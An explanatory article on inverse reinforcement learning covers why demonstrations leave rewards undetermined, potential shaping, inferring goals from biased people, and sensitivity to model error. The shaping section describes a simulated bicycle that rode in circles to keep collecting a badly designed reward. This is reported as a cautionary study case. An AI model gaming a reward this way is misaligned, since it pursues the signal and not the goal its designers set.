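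In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to a road network with hundreds of millions of states and a similar number of recorded trips. They compressed the network, divided the map among many computers and found better starting values for the calculation. According to Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, however, no piece of the map can be smaller than a metropolitan area.

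Google's new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses a computationally demanding probabilistic model close to the route the driver took and a planner that needs less computation further away. Engineers can move the boundary between the two to trade accuracy for speed. The resulting policy increased the share of trips on which the suggested route exactly matched the driver's by 16 to 24 per cent in relative terms, so a share of 50 per cent, for example, would have risen to between 58 and 62 per cent. The Decoder reports that Google's model has 360 million parameters, whereas the taxi study described routes with 22 features.

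## Why demonstrations leave the reward undetermined

Many rewards explain the same demonstrations equally well, and every method in the previous section has to deal with this. More demonstrations do not solve the problem, because a long enough record shows how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, but many rewards lead to exactly those frequencies. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, apart from specified changes such as adding a constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that earlier work often treated rewards as uniquely recoverable, but only by making extra assumptions about the data.

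### Potential shaping

One large family of equivalent rewards comes from attempts to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning. Engineers often add small rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, and these can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 for every step and receives 100 at the goal, with no discounting. Suppose an engineer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist can gain 1 from every round trip and keep collecting reward without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

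The cure is to subtract 3 for every step away from the goal, so that a round trip costs 2 again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule, potential shaping. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for going from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, add up the extra terms along any course of events s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting each step as usual:

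[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. After T steps, this leaves −Φ(s), where s is the starting state, and γᵀΦ(s_T), which shrinks to 0 as T grows. The value of every policy in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), so the policies keep their order and the best ones remain the best. Q-values are also expected returns from s, so they fall by Φ(s) too.

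The proof works for any dynamics, but it needs discounting and a fixed potential. Without discounting, the potential of the final state does not vanish, so if runs can end in several states, the learner may aim for the one with the highest potential. The usual solution is to give every final state a potential of 0. If the potential changes between the step into a state and the step out of it, the two terms no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials, whereas modern systems often revise their guidance during training.

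In the two rooms, let the potential be 0 in A and 5 in B, with a discount factor of 0.9 as before.

| Room and button | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| A, move | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B, move | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 | 3.1 |

The Q-values in A are the same as before, and those in B are all lower by 5, so the optimal policy is still to press "move" in A and "stay" in B. But someone who read the shaped rewards literally would misjudge what the demonstrator values, because the largest reward is now for walking into B, and staying there with the patient earns only 0.5.

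If the potential equals the value function, 9 in A and 10 in B, the shaped rewards for "stay" and "move" are −0.9 and 0 in A, and 0 and −1.9 in B. The negative rewards are the return lost by one wrong press, and the optimal value of both rooms is 0. A learner with this reward could ignore the future and still act optimally. As Klassen remarks, an approximate value function therefore makes a good potential for an engineer who wants to speed up learning. But an observer cannot distinguish a farsighted demonstrator with the original reward from one who cares only about avoiding the two wrong presses, because both behave the same way.

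Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is spelled out in *Robusta* (2021), a paper that uses the theorem. If an added term does not have this form, there are some dynamics and some original reward for which every policy that is optimal with the term is suboptimal without it. Potential shaping is thus the only addition that is safe for every task. Other changes may be safe for a particular task, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number is always safe. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

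### One free number for every state

Potential shaping gives many rewards that fit the same behaviour. Cao and colleagues found every reward that fits the behaviour of an entropy-regularised demonstrator, one that receives a bonus for randomness in its choices. They assume the observer knows the exact policy π, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature λ.

For such a demonstrator, the softmax formula implies that λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of the Q-value and solving for the reward gives

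r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v is the demonstrator's value function. The observer knows everything on the right except v. Cao and colleagues' first theorem is that v can be any function at all. Each choice gives exactly one reward, and a demonstrator with that reward would have v as its value function and π as its policy.

We can check this by computing Q-values from the formula's reward and the values v. The Q-value of an action is λ log π(a | s) + v(s), so exp(Q/λ) is π(a | s) × exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so λ log Σ exp(Q/λ) equals v(s). Therefore v is the only solution of the modified Bellman equation, and the softmax of these Q-values is π.

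In the two rooms at temperature 1, the demonstrator presses "move" in A about 67 per cent of the time and "stay" in B about 84 per cent of the time. If the observer guesses that v is 0 in both rooms, the formula gives rewards of −1.09 for "stay" and −0.41 for "move" in A, and −0.17 for "stay" and −1.86 for "move" in B. Under these rewards, the demonstrator has no preference between the rooms. Every button press carries a penalty, some larger than others, and the bonus for randomness offsets the penalties on average. No record of the demonstrator's button presses, however long, could rule out these rewards.

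With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the two rooms, the observer must work out four rewards from two probabilities. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, 100 of the 400 numbers are free. One of the free numbers is a constant added to every reward, which no observer of behaviour can detect.

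If we subtract one consistent reward from another, the logarithms cancel, leaving a potential-shaping term averaged over the possible next states. For this kind of demonstrator, potential shaping therefore accounts for all the ambiguity in rewards that depend on the state and action.

### What different demonstrators reveal

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares the three behavioural models that most IRL methods use. The demonstrator may be optimal, may maximise reward plus the entropy bonus (which the paper calls maximal causal entropy), or may be Boltzmann-rational, applying the softmax formula to ordinary Q-values, as in Bayesian IRL. The results apply to any algorithm that relies on one of these models, so a better algorithm would not remove the ambiguity in the reward.

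Letting the reward depend on the next state too adds another kind of ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so the demonstrator behaves the same way. The reward for a transition that never happens can be anything. For example, "stay" in room A never leads to B, so a reward of a million for that transition would not affect the demonstrations. Skalse and Abate call such changes *S′-redistribution*.

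| Demonstrator | Changes to the reward that leave its behaviour the same | Does its behaviour reveal how all policies rank? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Almost never |

The first two models leave the same things undetermined, even though they predict different behavior. In both, the ratio of two actions' probabilities determines the difference between their Q-values, but nothing determines the overall level of the Q-values in each state. An observer who assumes the wrong one of these models will infer a wrong reward, a problem the next section covers.

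An optimal demonstrator reveals much less. The observer can again choose any value function ψ. The demonstrator's actions must then satisfy

expected reward + γ × expected ψ(next state) = ψ(current state)

and for every other action the left-hand side must be smaller, by any amount. Suppose ψ is 9 in A and 10 in B, the correct values. The rewards for the two demonstrated presses are then fixed at 0 and 1. The reward for staying in A can be anything below 0.9, and the reward for leaving B anything below 1.9. Leaving B might therefore earn 1.8, more than staying there, and the optimal policy would still be to stay.

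As a result, the observer cannot compare policies that are not optimal. Suppose one learner starts in A and always presses "stay", while another starts in A and always presses "move". If staying in A earns 0 and leaving B earns 1.8, their returns are 0 and about 8.5. If leaving B earns −5 instead, the second learner's return falls to about −23.7. An optimal demonstrator would behave identically in both cases. A noisy demonstrator would leave B more often in the first case than in the second, so the observer could use the frequency of its mistakes to infer how bad each one is.

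Skalse and Abate's result for optimal demonstrators also assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. This assumption rules out a reward of 0 everywhere, which Ng and Russell's condition allows. Without it, the demonstrator could always take the left of two equally good paths, and the observer could not even work out which policies are optimal.

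The ambiguity from potential shaping remains even if people compare complete trajectories instead of demonstrating the task. Shaping changes the return of every trajectory from the same starting state by the same amount, so comparisons between them stay the same.

### Watching the same reward under different conditions

Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the Q-value, which adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes next. An observer who sees only the total can't separate the two parts, but can do so by comparing the behaviour of two demonstrators who have the same reward and weigh the future differently.

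Suppose a second demonstrator in the two rooms has the same reward and temperature but a discount factor of 0, so only immediate rewards affect its choices. It presses each button in A half of the time and "stay" in B 73 per cent of the time. Its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two buttons' probabilities) are therefore 0 in A and 1 in B. This means that the two buttons in A must earn the same reward, and staying in B must earn 1 more than leaving. The observer still has to work out how the rewards in A compare with those in B.

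The first demonstrator, with its discount factor of 0.9, supplies that comparison. It favours "move" in A with log-odds of 0.69, although the two buttons earn the same. The preference must come from the future, so 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)) = 0.69, and V(B) is about 0.76 higher than V(A). Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward for staying as log π + 0.1V in each room. Staying in B therefore earns

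(log 0.844 − log 0.335) + 0.1 × 0.76 = 1.00

more than staying in A. The observer has recovered the original reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the two demonstrators' discount factors or dynamics differ enough. Their condition is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. Each demonstrator has an unknown value for each of the n states, which makes 2n unknowns. Because both demonstrators have the same reward, each state-action pair gives one equation linking these unknowns. The reward's additive constant always stays undetermined, so the observer can identify the rest of the reward if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The test extends to three or more demonstrators.

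When only the discount factors differ, the test is simpler. The observer takes the table of transition probabilities for one action, subtracts the table for each other action, and checks that the results contain n − 1 independent rows. In the two rooms, subtracting the "move" table from the "stay" table gives the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These differ only in sign, so they count as one independent row, the one required. If both buttons did the same thing, every row would be 0 and no pair of discount factors would help.

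Rolland and colleagues tried both approaches on a grid of 100 squares where the learner's moves did not always go as intended. Two demonstrators who faced different amounts of randomness (40 and 20 per cent) revealed the reward up to a constant, as did two who faced the same randomness but had different discount factors.

Passing the test doesn't make the reward easy to find in practice. If the second demonstrator in the two rooms had a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0, it would press "move" in A 66.3 per cent of the time, against 66.5 per cent for the first. Each would have to press a button in A more than 100,000 times before this difference equalled its standard error. Small random errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the test pass wrongly, because they make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version, which requires the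 equations to be independent by a larger margin than estimation error could produce.

For some tasks, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward. Suppose the rooms have windows and the weather outside changes by itself. A demonstrator might love sunshine, but it can't influence the weather, so this preference never affects which button it presses. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when the state includes a variable like this, whose next value depends only on its current value. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm can't control its customers' demand or the stock market.

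All of this assumes that the demonstrators share one reward, which is a stronger assumption than the usual one that each demonstrator's reward is fixed. It is rarely safe to assume this of two people, since people who differ in patience probably also differ in what they like. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose surroundings change over time. This seems more realistic, but it requires the person's reward to stay the same throughout.

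An observer who can choose suitable environments can use optimal demonstrations to determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a scale factor. Cao and colleagues credit this result to work by Kareem Amin, Satinder Singh and Nan Jiang in 2016 and 2017.

### A deadline as a source of evidence

A single demonstrator can provide similar evidence if it faces a deadline. When it chooses its last action, it has almost no future to consider, so its choice reflects immediate rewards. Its earlier choices show how much it values each state.

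When the demonstrator in the two rooms has two presses left, it presses "move" in A 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when it has one left. The difference shows how much it prefers to be in B rather than A for the final press. Together with how often it chooses each button on its last press in each room, this is enough to recover all four rewards up to a constant.

Kim and colleagues analysed this case in 2021 for deterministic dynamics, and Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random dynamics. In a deterministic task, the observer can identify the reward if the demonstrator can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has at least d + 1 steps. The observer must also know any reward the demonstrator receives for its final state, and must see many separate runs to estimate how the demonstrator's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.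 The reward must not depend on time. If it could change at every step, the observer could again choose any value function, with a separate one for each step.

### Assumptions about the reward itself

Instead of collecting different data, the observer can assume that the reward has a simple structure, commonly that it depends only on the state. One entropy-regularised demonstrator is then often enough, because all actions in the same state earn the same immediate reward. If a demonstrator in the two rooms pressed "move" 73 per cent of the time in A and "stay" 73 per cent of the time in B, the observer could conclude that being in B earns about 1.11 more than being in A. Under the same assumption, an optimal demonstrator would reveal only that B earns at least as much as A.

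The behaviour may also show that this assumption is false. A reward for being in a room gives "move" in A and "stay" in B the same advantage, because both lead to B. The probabilities of 67 and 84 per cent differ, so they rule out every reward of this type. This is the correct result, because the original reward was for pressing "stay" in B, not just for being there.

Known features can help even more. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. The state combined 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity. The firm can't control its productivity, so two demonstrators did not determine a general reward. The equations had only 552 of the 799 independent rows needed. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, only three weights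 were left to find, and the demonstrations determined them exactly, including the constant. If the firm also cared about something else, such as keeping its workers, the calculation would still give three weights, but they would be wrong.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to change over time, which makes the ambiguity much worse. To limit it, they add one of two assumptions. The first is that changes are *sparse*, meaning that the reward stays constant except for rare switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches.

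The test used a 5 × 5 grid and runs of 50 steps, during which the reward switched five times. The algorithm found all five switches when given exact knowledge of the policy, and also when given 8 million recorded runs. From 1 million runs it found 3.5 on average, and from 200,000 about one, because a reward history with fewer switches was compatible with the smaller datasets. These are very large numbers of runs for such a small grid, and far more than anyone could record of a person.

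The other assumption is that the changing reward is *low-rank*, meaning that it always combines the same few features with varying weights. A thirsty walker might care mostly about water at first and later about getting home. The observer doesn't need to know the features in advance. Finding the smallest number of features that fits is computationally hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, a related quantity that standard methods handle well. In their test, the method recovered the home and water features. However, many sets of features fit equally well, and the researchers used the true features to choose which set to compare.

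Neither assumption is evidence about the demonstrator. When several rewards fit the demonstrations, the method selects the simple one, so a person whose wishes change every few minutes would appear to have steadier wishes than they do.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

The ambiguity matters little to an observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same setting. Skalse and Abate prove that if the demonstrator follows the entropy-regularised or the Boltzmann-rational model, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, provided the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. A learner that optimises any of these rewards will therefore get as good a policy as if it had the true one, so the learner in the two rooms can train on either the original rewards or 0, 4.5, 0.5 and −5.

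If an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action, the reward functions that fit its behavior all have the same optimal policies, but they may rank the other policies differently. This is harmless if the learner can find an optimal policy. In a large task, however, it usually finds only an imperfect one, and the inferred reward may lead it to choose a bad policy over a nearly perfect one.

Because of this, comparing an inferred reward with the true one number by number can be misleading. The original and shaped rewards in the two rooms differ by as much as 5 for a single press, yet they are equivalent. Two rewards that are both very close to 0 differ only slightly, but they can rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate propose distance measures that are 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike. A small distance guarantees that a learner loses little by optimising one reward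 instead of the other.

The ambiguity matters more when someone wants to know why the demonstrator acts as it does, or what it would do in other circumstances. Rolland and colleagues give the example of an economist who wants to predict how a tax on financial trades would affect investors. The investors' past behaviour is not enough, because the tax would change the consequences of each trade. Rewards that explain the past behaviour equally well may lead to different predictions under the tax, as a later section describes.

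## Inferring goals from people who make mistakes

Some ambiguity about goals remains even when the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses its actions, and with people the observer doesn't know how they choose. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumed good planning might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep over deadlines. More likely, the student underestimated the work, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy. The softmax models allow for random mistakes, but this one is systematic, because people usually underestimate how long their work will take.

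Without further assumptions, the observer cannot work out from people's behaviour both what they want and how they go wrong.

### Five explanations of one smoker

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias, so it serves as the behavioural model. The person's policy is π = p(R). The observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that have not arisen, and has to recover p and R from it.

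Suppose Mira means to stop smoking. Every morning she says so and throws her cigarettes away, and every evening she buys more and smokes them. All of the following pairs produce exactly this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | Stopping smoking is good |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Mira does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
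| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Mira does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and follows Mira's policy | 0 for everything |
| Reverses the reward, then plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | Stopping smoking is bad |

Most people would choose the explanation in the top row. But the others also predict that Mira will say she wants to stop, because saying so is one of her actions. Watching her in new surroundings would not show which explanation is right, since each pair reproduces her whole policy. A robot trying to help her might steer her away from the shop in the evening if it accepted the top row, but buy her cigarettes if it accepted the bottom row.

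For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as the planner that ignores the reward and always follows the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. A robot also cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward function.

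### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, and adding that code to a program for any pair in the table gives a program for Mira's policy. No pair's program can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

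The three pairs in the middle of the table also take very little code to build from the policy. A program for the reward in the second row, for instance, runs Mira's policy and checks whether the action matches. These three *degenerate* pairs are therefore close to the minimum length. The pair in the bottom row is about as simple as the one in the top row, because it only adds two reversals that cancel out.

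"About as simple" still allows some difference in program length. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as probable. If the intended pair were that much shorter than the degenerate ones, the prior would be enough to select it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is probably longer, but they state this only as a conjecture.

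Their main reason is that an explanation people would accept has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended planner must include such details and separate them from real preferences, whereas the degenerate pairs only have to reproduce the behaviour. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine what is a bias and what is a preference.

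These arguments are plausible but not conclusive. Mira's brain may contain something like a goal and a faulty planning process, and the shortest program for her behaviour might describe both. The intended pair would then need little extra code. But the degenerate pairs could contain the same program and be only slightly longer than it, and the theorem does not guarantee that the intended pair would be shorter than they are.

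Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't either, since each degenerate pair has one very simple part.

### Assumptions about when people are rational

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people are likely to want or when they act rationally. The observer might assume, for example, that Mira's calm statements in the morning are better evidence of her wishes than her actions during a craving, but no record of her behaviour could prove this. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that statements about what is the case never imply what ought to be without a further premise.

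People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share the assumptions behind these judgements and didn't get them from observation alone. The theorem therefore shows that inferring goals requires some information besides behaviour, not that the task is hopeless.

Evidence about a person's goals might come from the process that produces their behaviour. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. An observer who could inspect her reasoning could tell whether she had calculated the odds or studied Bob's manner, but would first have to know what the symbols in her reasoning stood for.

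### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough in practice. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and added either the assumption that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks or the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

Their demonstrators were programs that moved around randomly generated 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One program planned optimally. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, one was underconfident about this, and two were tempted by nearby rewards, though only one of those two foresaw the temptation. Each program also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how a demonstrator planned, and the researchers then adjusted the rewards until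 the network's output matched the demonstrations. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrated policies. When some rewards were known, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 of these policies and inferred rewards for the other 1,000.

The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an agent earns by planning optimally for the inferred reward. The table shows the average of the published scores for the six demonstrators of each type.

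| What the observer did | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assumed noisily rational planning | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned planner and reward together, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learned both together, without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Used an exact planner instead of a network | 96 | 48 | 72 |

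The method predicted behaviour best without a near-optimal starting point, but the rewards it then inferred were almost useless. When the researchers moved the walls, this version predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which a planner and a reward can each be wrong and still predict behaviour well together.

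Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network as the planner is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for which an exact planner scored 98 per cent and the learned planners about 87. The exact planner also did better for the biased demonstrators without noise, even though its model of them was slightly wrong. But for the noisy demonstrators it scored only 48 per cent on average, far below the learned planners. So their conclusion holds only when the exact planner's assumption about noise is roughly right.

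### What a biased demonstrator reveals

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also used simulations, because researchers who study real people don't know the true reward. They produced eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For instance, a lower discount factor makes the demonstrator short-sighted, and exaggerating the chances of good outcomes makes it optimistic. They then calculated the exact probability of each possible reward given the demonstrations, in 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions.

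Treating a biased demonstrator as noisily rational could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the demonstrations. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see as far as the large one. An observer who assumes the person considered both will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good.

With the correct model, however, bias often helped. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had some strength at which the demonstrator revealed more about its reward than a rational one. A driving simulation shows how. A driver with one of four possible rewards had to merge into traffic, and planned either three, five or seven steps ahead. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four rewards. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. An observer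 who knew how far ahead the driver planned gave the true reward a probability of about 50 per cent for three steps, 44 per cent for five and 25 per cent for seven, where 25 per cent is no better than a guess. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the paper's scores.)

When the observer knew the kind of bias but not its strength, it often did better than with the noisily rational model. It did better even when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. This is the best evidence that an imperfect model of human psychology can be useful, though each simulated demonstrator had only one bias and real people have many.

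### How much error a model can tolerate

Simulations can test only a few errors at a time. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mismatches between the assumed and the real demonstrator are harmless. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee under any mismatch. But the Boltzmann-rational model still gives a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Mira doesn't meet this condition, because on most evenings she does what she would rather not do.

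Ranking all policies correctly is harder. The Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised models both achieve it when the observer assumes the wrong temperature, but not under any other mismatch. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics, none of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They use a distance measure of the kind described earlier, which reaches 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. If the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

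The two rooms from earlier show why. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Potential shaping with 0.89 doesn't change the behavior this observer predicts, so the inferred reward might include a potential of 1,000 in room B. Under the true discount factor, the added terms don't fully cancel, leaving a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends in B. The penalty outweighs the reward of 1 for staying there, so a learner that plans with 0.9 would avoid the patient. If the learner also planned with 0.89, it would behave correctly in these rooms and nobody would notice the error.

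An incorrect model of the dynamics can be just as harmful. Suppose the "move" button in A fails 1 per cent of the time, but the observer believes it always works. The observer then thinks that pressing it and remaining in A never happens, and might set the reward for that outcome at a million. Because the button does fail 1 per cent of the time, this would add 10,000 to the average reward for each press.

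These are worst cases. An algorithm biased toward small rewards would select neither. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, provided the set still includes the true reward.

They also show that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. If staying in B earns 0.01, an entropy-regularised demonstrator at temperature 1 presses "stay" there 50.4 per cent of the time. If it earns −0.01, the demonstrator does so 49.6 per cent of the time. An error of one percentage point can therefore change the inferred reward from positive to negative. The distance measure ignores the size of rewards, so it counts this reversal as the largest possible error even though the demonstrator's preference is very weak.

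### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too find that an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. Their example is contrived, however: the demonstrator departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the record. Under milder conditions they prove that

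average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The left-hand side compares the inferred and true parameters of the reward, such as the weights on its features. The KL divergence compares the person's action probabilities with the model's, averaged over the states the person visits, and c describes how strongly those probabilities respond to the reward. If a person takes one of two actions 84 per cent of the time and the model predicts 80 per cent, the divergence is about 0.005. With c = 0.1, the average squared error is then at most about 0.11. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so it is worth improving the model of the person.

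The proof requires the action probabilities to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, but report that many natural biases satisfy it. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This held both for simulated biases and for a bias they derived from real human demonstrations.

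This result and Skalse and Abate's can both be true, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward. Potential shaping breaks this assumption, because it changes the reward without changing any action probability. In that direction c is 0, so the formula gives no limit. The large errors that Skalse and Abate found for a wrong discount factor lie in this direction. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues compare rewards number by number, which can be misleading, as noted earlier.

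The optimistic result therefore applies once someone has restricted the possible rewards enough to remove the ambiguity, for example to weighted sums of a few known features. A better model of the person's behavior can then make the error manageable. Without such a restriction, even an almost perfect model guarantees very little. But the restriction is itself an assumption about what people want, and if it excludes the true reward, the guarantee no longer applies.

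### Recent work on attention and foresight

Newer models describe particular human limits in detail. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who plan using only the objects they notice. A driver who overlooks a patch of ice will drive over it, and an observer who assumes the driver notices everything may think the driver doesn't mind the risk.

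They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, then estimated these tendencies from 125 drives each. A tendency to ignore parked cars was more dangerous than a tendency to ignore cones, but harder to detect. The penalty was 100 points for hitting a parked car and only 10 for hitting a cone, so in the model even biased drivers usually paid attention to parked cars, which left less evidence of the bias. The observer in these tests already knew the reward, so the tests don't show whether one can infer attention and reward together. Rawat and Rust describe a method that attempts this by testing whether a person's choices are consistent with maximising a reward minus a penalty for paying attention.

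*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. Standard IRL assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. The new method trains several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

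The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's, on road layouts and traffic scenarios not used in training.

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with variable foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

More realistic planning clearly improved the predictions but changed the inferred rewards much less. The rewards from the two IRL methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Training the same method twice gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers, so changing the planning model made little more difference than retraining.

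This could mean that the inferred reward is robust to errors in the planning model, or that both methods make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the inferred rewards with a known true reward, and predictive accuracy can't show which explanation is right. Behaviour cloning predicted best without inferring any reward, and in Shah and colleagues' experiment the best predictions came with the worst inferred rewards.

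Links to personality could show whether the method measures something real, but the evidence so far is mixed. More impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when a car was close ahead, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for task scores, but the estimated changes varied considerably between training runs. Among pedestrians, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

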